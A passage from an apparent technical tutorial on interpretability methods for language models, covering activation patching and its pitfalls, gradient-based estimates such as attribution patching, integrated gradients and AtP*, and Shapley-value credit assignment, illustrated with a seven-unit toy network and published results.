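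2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings.
3. In the restored run, the subject is still noisy, but the researcher puts back one saved state at one token and one layer.

The score for that state is its indirect effect:

indirect effect = P("Seattle") in the restored run − P("Seattle") in the corrupted run

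Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, since the model makes its prediction there. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

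Meng and colleagues then tested the role of the MLPs by holding them at their corrupted values while restoring a state. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of it. The states in the lowest layers evidently act through the MLPs in the middle layers. They concluded that these MLPs retrieve stored facts about a subject as the model processes the subject's last token.

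Later researchers found this result less stable. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reproduced the averages and found a weaker pattern, which many individual facts don't show at all. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that several details of the experiment's design affect the results.

Meng and colleagues restored MLP outputs in several adjacent layers at once. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* explains that restoring a single MLP has little effect. Zhang and Nanda compared joint restoration with the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers separately. With windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high, respectively. The layers may have a combined effect that none has alone, or restoring them all may keep corrupted information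 from re-entering between them. In either case, the score measures the effect of restoring the whole window and can't be assigned to the layer at its center.

### Noise, contrast inputs and targets

Zhang and Nanda also replaced the noise with a natural contrast input, for example changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". On 145 pairs of factual prompts, the sharp peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL almost disappeared. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, the natural contrast gave the sharper peak, so they don't conclude that noise exaggerates peaks.

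Zhang and Nanda also tested noise on the sentence about Mary and John. On clean prompts, the name mover heads in GPT-2 small put an average attention weight of 0.58 on the correct name. When a natural contrast changes the second "John" to "Mary", "John" becomes the right answer and the heads switch to it. With noise on that token instead, they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the earlier heads that direct the name movers recovered the whole logit difference in the natural contrast run but only about half of it in the noisy one. Noise also gave a negative score to a head that normally helps with the task. Noise seems to partly break the model, so a restored component can fail just because the components that read its output no longer work properly.

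Even among natural contrasts, what patching finds depends on which word the researcher changes. Patching that changed the second "John" missed most of the name movers, but when Zhang and Nanda changed the two names in the first clause, almost every version found all three. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes while exploring, because each one isolates a single property. To confirm a proposed set of components, they recommend using a wide range of changes to replace everything outside the set and checking that the behavior remains.

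The choice of target can matter as much. In the factual prompts with a natural contrast, Zhang and Nanda found that the last subject token had 4.33 times the total effect of the middle subject tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect by logit difference. The importance of the last subject token therefore depends partly on measuring probability.

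Probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. Patching such a component into the contrast run should lower the answer's probability, but that probability may already be close to zero. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the original answer's probability fell to 0.0005. Patching then identified both negative name movers when they measured logit difference, but neither when they measured probability.

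They recommend the logit difference for this reason. Heimersheim and Nanda agree, but warn that a patch that damages the model indiscriminately can look like a partial recovery. The model is usually confident in the wrong answer in the contrast run, and any such damage makes it less confident, which lowers the wrong answer's logit. Checking the two logits separately shows whether the right answer's logit has risen.

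### Later layers that compensate

Ablation can also fail because the model adapts to it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared two scores for each layer of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. One was the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top token, as measured by projection onto the vocabulary. The other was the fall in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. Without adaptation, it should be at least as large, because the replacement removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

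Later layers can partly compensate for an ablated one. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before. Some late MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit also lowered it less when an earlier layer had stopped raising it. These effects were strongest for ablated middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating a layer that directly adds 3 to the logit would thus reduce it by only about 0.9.

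This Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so something else must produce the effect. Researchers had suspected dropout when they saw backup heads in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components and so favors models that can work without them.

Unlike the redundant units e1 and e2, which are both active from the start, a backup layer changes what it does in response to the ablation. In both cases, a small effect doesn't show that a component is unimportant in the intact model. This backup behavior also complicates automated searches that repeatedly remove whichever component seems to matter least (a later section covers these). Compensation is usually incomplete, so ablating an important layer still tends to have some effect. A researcher who suspects compensation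 can project the later layers' outputs before and after the ablation to see which ones changed.

### Patching a direction within a component

Researchers often want to patch a single direction because a whole head or MLP output carries many features at once. For a direction v of length one, and a component's activations A and B on two prompts, patching from A into B gives

patched B = B + (v · A − v · B) v

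This patch replaces B's component along v and leaves the components orthogonal to v unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can succeed along a direction the model doesn't use.

Take a component with two dimensions. The first is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but nothing downstream reads it. Later layers do read the second, but it is 0 on both prompts. Patching the whole vector turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0), and the output stays the same. Now patch only along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2:

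patched B = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The patch sets the second dimension to 1, a value it had on neither prompt, and this changes the output. The diagonal differs between the prompts only because the first dimension does, and that dimension has no effect on the output. The change in output comes from the second dimension, which was the same on both prompts before the patch.

This can happen in many ways in MLPs because they have more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so many patterns of neuron activity leave the MLP's output unchanged. The risk is greatest with methods such as distributed alignment search (DAS), which learn the direction v by maximizing the effect of the patch. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the task with Mary and John and found a direction that seemed to encode the position of the names, but it was in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the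 task. They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further tests of its role, so they don't reject the method.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the examples found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

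The same arithmetic allows a more charitable description of the two-dimensional example, in which the component carries the feature along both diagonals, (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their effects normally cancel. The patch changes one diagonal, so the effects no longer cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle but find it implausible, because their results suggest that such a pair exists in every MLP layer between two components that communicate the feature. The objection about the definition seems fair, but a successful patch still isn't sufficient evidence by itself. Patching the whole component is a simple extra check. If that has no effect while patching a direction inside it has a large one, the researcher needs other evidence that the model uses the direction.

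### States the model never produces

Neither prompt produces the vector (0, 1) in this example. Ordinary patches have a milder form of the same problem. Giving e1 its contrast value in the main run leaves e1 at 0 and e2 at 1, and although each value is normal, neither input produces this combination.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that patching individual coordinates almost unavoidably produces states that the model doesn't reach naturally. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disk of radius r around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disk. With enough patches, the same thing happens for any shape other than a box aligned with the coordinates. They also found that adding a mean difference, replacing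 activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and applying DAS all moved language models' activations away from their natural distribution.

This displacement is often harmless because later layers ignore it. Grant and colleagues built a small network to show when it causes harm. The network has three hidden units and assigns inputs to class A if any of them is active. Natural inputs from class A activate the first or second unit, and those from class B activate none. Adding the mean difference between the classes to either of two class B inputs switches the answer to A, but for one of them the only active unit is the third, which no natural input activates. The switch could therefore be mistaken for confirmation that the direction encodes the class. In an extended version of the network, the same patch produces A in some contexts and an unrelated third class in others, so testing only a few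 contexts could miss the problem.

Grant and colleagues partly remedy this by training the intervention with a penalty that pulls patched activations toward natural ones with the same intended properties. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the activations closer to natural ones without making the patches less accurate. In simulated tasks, directions learned with such a penalty also transferred better to new classes. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller displacement may still activate an unused pathway, and that they have no general way to tell harmful cases from harmless ones.

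They recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their usual range. Software has begun to include such checks. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the reward models that score responses during training, warns that zero ablation is always out of range and that its results should be read alongside the output of a divergence-measuring tool. The concern is greatest for strong interventions, such as the patching experiments cited by Grant and colleagues that multiplied feature values by up to 15.

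### Whether intervention is the gold standard

An intervention directly tests the narrow claim that replacing a particular component with a particular value changes the target on particular inputs. For that claim, every other signal is at best a prediction of the intervention's result, so it makes sense to check probes, projections and magnitudes against interventions rather than the reverse.

Zhang and colleagues go further and say that causal attribution gives definitive evidence that a component drives the output. This claim is reasonable when a researcher patches a whole component with a value from a natural contrast input and patching random components has much less effect. It is too strong for a direction that an optimizer selected for its effect, or for a patched value far outside the normal range. Even after a clean result, another component might have passed the same test, as Joshi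 and colleagues warn.

Negative results are less trustworthy than positive ones. A component can score zero because the model doesn't use it, but also because another component does the same job, a later layer compensates, or the contrast input leaves its value unchanged. Units a, b and e1 all score zero when their values in the main run are replaced with their contrast values, but only a is unused. Trying a second replacement value and patching in the other direction would distinguish all three.

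Ablation and patching take a lot of compute because each component needs a separate model run for every input, replacement value and direction. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 that Tang and colleagues studied has about 2.3 million neurons, so patching each neuron once on a single pair of prompts would take about 2.3 million runs. Researchers therefore often test only layers and heads this way, or use gradients to estimate the effects of all the patches at once.

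## Gradients as estimates of an intervention's effect

Patching takes even more computation if a researcher treats each neuron at each token position as a separate component. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion such components in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. With gradients, a researcher can estimate the effects of patching all of them after only a few passes through the model.

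The gradient g of the target F with respect to a component's output o contains, for each entry of o, the rate at which F changes as that entry changes. A small change Δ in o therefore changes F by about g · Δ.

Zero ablation changes o by Δ = −o, so F should fall by about g · o. This product is called gradient times activation. Patching in the value o′ from a contrast input changes o by Δ = o′ − o, which gives

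effect of patching ≈ g · (o′ − o)

This estimate is called attribution patching.

A single backward pass computes the slope for every component by applying the chain rule from F back toward the input. To get a component's slope, the pass takes everything that directly uses the component's output, multiplies each one's slope by its sensitivity to the component, and adds the products. It has already computed those slopes because it works backward. One forward pass on each input gives o and o′, so attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, regardless of the number of components.

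In the seven-unit network, the main input gives these scores:

| Unit | Activation | Gradient | Gradient × activation | Fall in F under zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| c | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| d | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| m | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| e1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| e2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns agree because the network is linear apart from the cap on m. Unlike activation size, the product doesn't depend on a neuron's scale, because a rescaling that makes the activation ten times larger also makes the gradient ten times smaller.

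In real models, the product of gradient and activation does better than either factor alone. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* uses it to score neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, with the log-probability of the model's top token as the target. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18 included 17 of the 28 that earlier researchers had linked to addition, and 14 of the 15 they had linked to arithmetic with weekdays. The paper also uses several scores to find groups of neurons and tests them by ablation. Groups found with the product accounted for at least one layer's contribution on 9.9% of prompts, compared with 6.3% for the gradient alone and 2.7% for activation size alone. Shuffling neurons between groups gave 2.9%, so activation size did no better than chance.

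### Saturation and integrated gradients

A gradient describes F only near the component's current value. Suppose e2 were 0 and e1 were 2 in the seven-unit network. Unit m would still be at its maximum of 1, and a small change to e1 would make no difference, so e1's gradient would be zero. Yet setting e1 to zero would lower F by 4. This failure, called saturation, is common in attention, where a head may put nearly all its weight on one token. A slight change to the head's query then barely moves the weight, even if the query from the contrast input would shift it to a different token.

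Integrated gradients address saturation by averaging the slope along a straight path from a baseline õ, often zero, to the actual value o. For entry k,

IG_k = (o_k − õ_k) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂o_k at õ + α(o − õ)) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual value. In practice, researchers average the slope at a limited number of points. The method comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which applies it to input features, with a black image as one possible baseline. Its main attraction is a property called completeness:

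IG_1 + IG_2 + … = F(o) − F(õ)

Moving all five upstream units of the toy network from zero to their main values shows the benefit of averaging slopes along the path. Units e1 and e2 each have a slope of 4 over the first half of the path, where e1 + e2 is below 1, and a slope of zero over the second half. Their average slope is 2, so each gets a score of 2. Units a, b and c get scores of 0, 2 and 3. The five scores add up to 9, the value of F on the main input.

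Ablating e1 has zero effect, even though its score is 2. If e1 moves alone while e2 stays at 1, the slope with respect to e1 is zero along the whole path, so its integrated gradients score is also zero. Researchers must therefore choose between moving components together, which takes few passes and reveals redundant parts, and moving them one at a time, which estimates the effect of each individual intervention.

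Completeness determines the sum of the attributions but not their individual values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is unique, though it is the only method that satisfies some longer lists of axioms. The Shapley value, a closely related method, uses a different kind of average to divide the total.

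In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared gradient-based estimates with true patching on the five components with the largest effects. Across 14 combinations of model and task, attribution patching's average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. Integrated gradients, applied to one component at a time with ten steps, had a smaller error in all nine combinations tested. On the task with Mary and John in GPT-2, the error fell from 18% to 3%, but on factual recall in Pythia-410M it fell only from 69% to 64%.

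The 64% is puzzling because, by completeness, a component's integrated gradients should add up to the exact effect of patching it if the path has enough steps. A more accurate way of taking the steps gave almost the same error, so part of the gap may not come from the approximation. Ten backward passes per component also take more compute than the single forward pass needed to patch it.

### Knowledge neurons

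In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Dai et al. used integrated gradients to look for facts inside BERT. They gave the model fill-in-the-blank sentences, took the probability of the correct word as the target, and scored MLP neurons using a baseline of zero. Because a neuron might respond to the wording of one sentence, they kept only neurons that scored highly across many paraphrases of the same fact. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct word by about 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by about 31%. The same changes to neurons chosen by activation size had almost no effect.

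These interventions support the claim that the neurons affect recall, but the name "knowledge neurons" implies that they also store knowledge. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* found that the same editing methods can change how a model handles grammar, so the neurons may hold patterns of word use that cover both facts and grammar.

### Cancellation and AtP*

Estimates also fail when a component has large effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises F by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect.

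Kramár and colleagues designed AtP* to deal with saturation and cancellation. For queries and keys, it calculates the attention weights that the patched value would produce, and uses the gradient only for the computation after them. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes. To disrupt cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer blocked, and averages the absolute values of the results. In the example, blocking the layer responsible for the −9 leaves an estimate of 10, so the neuron no longer looks negligible.

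In one test on Pythia-12B, the blocking step greatly improved the ranks of the three most important neurons that plain attribution patching had missed. Two of the three had direct effects more than five times their total effects, as the cancellation explanation predicts. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation caused the miss, it was between indirect routes.

Kramár and colleagues report how many passes it takes to find and confirm the most important components, not how closely the estimates match true effects. This suits screening, where the main risk is that an important component scores too low to be shortlisted. To check what the shortlist missed, they patch random subsets of the remaining components and calculate an upper bound on the largest effect among them. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative they tried except AtP*. They recommend the full AtP* for single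 pairs of prompts. For many prompts, they recommend using just the attention correction for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons, since averaging over prompts makes cancellation less of a problem.

### Errors from the rest of the network

The attention correction deals with a nonlinearity right after the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that for the heads and neurons they studied, most of the error came from the response of the whole downstream network. To second order, the error is

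true effect − estimate ≈ ½ Δᵀ H Δ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F, which describes how the slopes themselves change. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function had almost no correlation with this network-wide curvature (0.04), and correcting estimates with it made them much worse. One casualty of such errors in GPT-2 was a head known to detect repeated names. It ranked 7th by true patching but 27th by attribution patching, which understated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

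Zhang and Wang add the second-order term to the estimate. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2, this lowered the error from 18% to 12%, and to 3% when they split the change into five steps. In Pythia-410M, the single-step version raised the error from 22% to 47% because the change was too large for the approximation. The correction needs at least one forward and two backward passes for each component, so patching that component directly would take less computation and give the exact effect.

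Relevance patching keeps the low cost of attribution patching by changing the backward pass instead. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient ρ:

effect of patching ≈ ρ · (o′ − o)

Relevance patching computes ρ with rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining image classifiers. The rules treat some quantities as constants, including the attention weights and the divisor in the normalization step, which makes the model closer to linear for the backward pass. On 100 prompts like the one about Mary and John, the scores for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large had a correlation with true patching of 0.956 for relevance patching and 0.006 for attribution patching.

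That is the most striking case, and it comes from a single task. The gains were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream, where patching changes a whole vector at once and a linear estimate can be less accurate. Holding attention weights fixed means the estimate misses any effect a head has by changing where later heads attend, which is how some of the important heads in this task work. Changing the backward pass does not always help. GIM, which also changes it, was less accurate than attribution patching on 12 of the 13 combinations where Zhang and Wang tested both, though its designers had optimized it for scoring connections.

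Another solution is to patch a few components and use the errors in their estimates to correct other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign. They patched a small sample of neurons in each layer of Gemma 2 9B, added the sample's median error to every unpatched neuron's estimate, and used their remaining computing time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. The average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time only to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. Errors also recur across prompts. On factual recall, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in the estimates of heads' average effects by 75% to 79%. Averaging attribution patching estimates over more prompts would not have removed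 these errors, because they don't cancel out.

### Fisher scores for weights

Gradients can score weights as well as activations, but averaging them over many inputs causes a problem. Training pushes the average gradient of the loss toward zero, so even important weights can have averages close to zero on text like the training data. Fisher scores avoid this by squaring each gradient before averaging:

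Fisher score of weight θ = average of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θ)²

Here p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to output y on input x. If y is drawn from the model's own predictions, changing the weight by a small amount δ shifts the model's output distribution by a KL divergence of about ½ × score × δ². KL divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Many researchers instead use the correct answers from a dataset as y, which makes this interpretation of the score less exact.

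Squaring removes the sign, so a high score doesn't indicate whether the weight helps or hurts. The score also measures sensitivity to a change in the weight, not the effect of removing it. Removing the weight means setting δ = −θ, which makes the estimate ½ × score × θ². Heads can be ranked by adding up the scores of the weights in each one, and *Mechanist* used Fisher information in this way to choose heads for ablation. A weight that matters for all text will score highly on any dataset, so a search for one behavior also needs scores from unrelated text for comparison.

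### Sanity checks from image models

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested gradient methods meant to highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the decision should change. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, barely did. Maps from integrated gradients and from gradient times input still looked like the input image, partly because both methods multiply by the pixel values.

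The experiments suggest two risks for gradient scores of heads or neurons, but because they concerned pixels, they don't show that these scores are unreliable. Multiplying by the activation can keep a very active component near the top of a ranking even when the gradient carries little information. Rules that alter the backward pass, such as those used in relevance patching, can also make scores less dependent on the trained weights. Researchers can test for both by randomizing the layers above a component and checking whether the ranking changes.

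Passing this test would show only that the scores depend on what the model has learned. Attribution patching uses the trained model's gradients, and its scores for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large were still unrelated to the true effects. Patching a sample of components is a better test because it measures the accuracy of the estimates directly.

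## Shapley values for sharing credit among components

Redundancy is a problem for any method that changes one component at a time. In the seven-unit network, single ablations give e1 and e2 no credit because either one alone is enough. Ablating every group of components would expose the redundancy, but it would produce a number for each group instead of a ranking of components. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game, combines these results into one score per component.

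The components are the players, and they join one at a time in a random order. Until a component joins, it has some uninformative value such as zero, and afterwards it has its normal value. Let v(S) be the target when only the components in the set S have joined. A component's Shapley value is the average change in v when it joins, taken over all possible orders. With n components, component i gets

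φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. As Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order.

Suppose the five upstream units are the players, and an absent unit is set to zero. Unit a never changes F, b adds 2 whenever it joins, and c adds 3. Unit e1 adds 4 if it joins before e2 and nothing if it joins after, because e2 has already raised m to its maximum. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so e1 and e2 each get a Shapley value of 2.

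| Unit | Change in F if it joins last | Change in F if it joins first | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| c | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| e1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| e2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| **Sum** | **5** | **13** | **9** |

Zero ablation measures only what a unit adds when it joins last, so it misses e1 and e2. Measuring what a unit adds when it joins first counts their shared 4 points twice. The Shapley values add up to F, but e1's value of 2 doesn't predict the result of any single intervention, because adding or removing e1 changes F by 4 if e2 is absent and by 0 if e2 is present.

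### Why this average

Four axioms single out the Shapley value among all ways of dividing the total:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v with every player minus v with none. This is the property called completeness in integrated gradients.
- Symmetry: two players that add the same amount to every set of other players get the same score.
- Null player: a player that never changes v gets zero.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two quantities, each player's score is the sum of its scores for the two.

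Shapley values are additive and, more generally, linear, so when the target is a logit difference, a head's score is its score for the first logit minus its score for the second.

The proof that no other division satisfies all four starts by writing any game as a weighted sum of simple games, each with value 1 if all members of some group are present and 0 otherwise. In a simple game, players outside the group must get zero, and the members must split the 1 equally. Additivity then determines the division for every other game. For example, the contribution of m in the seven-unit network is 4 if e1 is present, plus 4 if e2 is present, minus 4 if both are. Unit e1 gets 4 from the first term and −2 from the last (half of −4), for a total of 2.

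### From input features to filters and heads

Much of the Shapley value's popularity in machine learning comes from SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They considered explanations that consist of a constant plus one term for each feature present in the input. Among these, only the Shapley values make the sum equal the prediction, give missing features zero, and never lower a feature's score when the model changes so that the feature contributes more to every combination of other features. In SHAP, the players are input features, such as words or pixels, and v(S) is the model's expected output given only the features in S.

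SHAP scores therefore locate influential parts of the input, not the heads or neurons that process them. To locate internal units like these, a researcher has to treat them as the players.

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applied Shapley values to all 17,216 filters (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image) in the image classifier Inception-v3. Ghorbani and Zou used the network's accuracy as v and replaced each absent filter's output with its average over a set of images. Removing the ten highest-scoring filters cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou point out that the simpler method of scoring one layer at a time, as if its neurons were input features, ignores interactions between layers.

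In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) used Shapley values to score the 144 attention heads of XLM-R, a multilingual model they had fine-tuned only on English. They wanted to find heads that reduce accuracy in other languages. Shapley values can identify such heads because they can be negative, whereas the gradient-based score used for comparison measures only how sensitive the model is to a head. One head in layer six helped in Swahili but hurt accuracy in all 14 other languages. Removing the heads with reliably negative scores raised accuracy on a test of logical inference by 0.4 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the language. The largest gain was in tagging Chinese words by part of speech, where removing 18 heads raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%. Removing 18 random heads also raised it, to 55.3%, so some of the gain wasn't specific to the chosen heads. Removing heads chosen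 by the gradient-based score lowered it to 48.9%.

The players can also be parts of a single attention head. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides a head's importance among its queries, keys and values, each of which can come from the main prompt or a contrast prompt. With three players there are only eight combinations, so the method can run them all and compute exact Shapley values.

Shapley values don't help if v measures the wrong quantity. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) ranks heads for pruning by an approximate Shapley value, but it bases v on the entropy of the heads' attention patterns. A high score means that a head varies in where it attends, alone or together with other heads, but doesn't show that the head contributes to the model's output.

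### Estimating the average

An exact calculation requires computing v for all 2ⁿ sets of players, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 players. XLM-R's 144 heads would require about 2 × 10⁴³ evaluations. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compared 24 algorithms and found that they differ in how they remove a feature and, separately, in how they approximate the average. Two accurate algorithms can therefore disagree because they remove features differently.

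Permutation sampling draws random orders of the players, adds the players one at a time, and averages the change each one makes. According to *Selective Explanations* (2024), m orders of d features take md + 1 evaluations. Running each order backwards as well improves the estimate. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that a single order and its reverse give the exact answer if players interact only in pairs, as they do in the seven-unit network. In the order a, b, c, e1, e2, unit e1 adds 4 and e2 adds nothing. The reverse order swaps these values, so e1 and e2 each average 2.

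For large networks, Ghorbani and Zou used two shortcuts. They stopped removing filters in a given order once the network had effectively failed, and they kept sampling only filters that might still belong in the top 100. Each shortcut reduced the computation by nearly a factor of ten. Held and Yang stopped each order when fewer than half of the heads remained. Their scores therefore measure what heads contribute in a mostly intact model. These scores are arguably more useful for pruning, but they are no longer exact Shapley values.

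KernelSHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, treats the problem as a regression. It evaluates v on many sets and fits a linear model with one coefficient per player. Each set S gets the weight

(n − 1) / [(number of sets of size |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]

With five players, a set of one or four gets a weight of 0.2, and a set of two or three gets 0.067. The weight is infinite for the empty and full sets, so the fit must match both exactly. When the fit includes all possible sets, its coefficients equal the Shapley values. In practice, KernelSHAP samples the sets, and *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) notes that sampling each set together with its complement substantially improves the estimates.

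Other estimators take advantage of a particular kind of model. TreeSHAP computes exact values quickly for decision trees, so in a transformer it is useful only for explaining a tree trained on the model's activations. It often disagrees with KernelSHAP because one of its two versions fills in missing features according to the tree's own splits. Deep SHAP approximates the values for a neural network by working backward through it and combining the values of its simple parts. FastSHAP trains a second network to predict the values in one pass.

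Integrated gradients computes a related quantity, the Aumann-Shapley value, which raises all players together instead of adding them one at a time. The two methods assign the same credit in the seven-unit network. If e1 were 3 instead of 1, the Shapley value would still give e1 and e2 2 points each, because either one alone is enough to bring m to its maximum. Integrated gradients would give e1 3 points and e2 1, because e1 would supply three quarters of their sum.

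### A test on SAE features

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether SHAP finds the SAE features that affect a language model. They used GPT-2 Small, an SAE with 32,768 features at layer 7, and sentences from movie reviews. They trained two probes to predict from the features whether a sentence was positive. One was a linear probe that used all the features and was 76.1% accurate. The other was a small neural network (an MLP) that was 73.5% accurate and used only 116 features that the linear probe used and that were active on at least 5% of sentences.

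They then scored the features with SHAP, integrated gradients, and the gradient multiplied by the input's distance from a baseline. For the linear probe, these three methods are mathematically identical. For the MLP, where they used Deep SHAP, the methods' rankings of features by size of score correlated at 0.42 to 0.80. A ranking by the size of the MLP's input weights had almost no correlation with any of them.

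To measure the actual effects of the 116 features, Xie and Al-Moubayed increased each one at the last token and recorded the change in GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful". "Importance" is the correlation between the size of a feature's score and the size of this change, and "direction" takes the signs into account.

| Probe | Method | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
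| Linear | SHAP and both gradient methods | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| MLP | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| MLP | Integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| MLP | Gradient × distance | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| MLP | Input weight | −0.011 | no sign |

After correction for multiple tests, neither the 0.197 nor any direction score other than 0.410 was statistically significant. The methods evidently agree with one another much better than with the interventions, so their agreement is poor evidence that they have found the right features.

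Averaging may explain part of the failure to predict direction. For a linear probe, a feature's SHAP value on one sentence is its weight times the difference between its activation and its average over 100 background sentences. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged these values over 2,000 other sentences from the same dataset. The average difference should be close to zero for every feature, with a sign that depends largely on chance. Scores for individual sentences avoid this problem. When they ablated features active in a sentence, that sentence's own scores predicted direction better than the averaged scores did, although the correlations were only 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the MLP. The sentence's own scores did not predict importance better than the averaged scores.

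Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment came from. When they added a short clause with a sentiment word, SHAP had an AUROC of 0.792 for identifying the features whose activations had changed. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.520, barely above chance, even though GPT-2's logits moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

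These results are hard to use to judge SHAP because SHAP explained the probes, while the interventions measured GPT-2. The SHAP values for the linear probe are exact, so their weak correlation with the interventions mostly shows that the probe and the language model use the features differently. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) has the same limitation, since it computes SHAP values for heads from a classifier trained to predict whether the model's answer is correct.

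A more direct test would use GPT-2's own logit difference as v and the SAE features as players. Even then, correct Shapley values needn't match the effects of changing features one at a time, as e1 shows.

### Absent players and unnatural combinations

The scores depend on which values absent units take. If absent units take their contrast values instead of zero, b's score drops from 2 to 0 and the scores add up to 7, the difference in F between the two inputs. If they take their average values, e1 and e2 score 0 and c scores 1.5. Every ablation involves the same choice, so this is hardly a reason to prefer single ablations, but a Shapley value can't be interpreted unless its baseline is stated.

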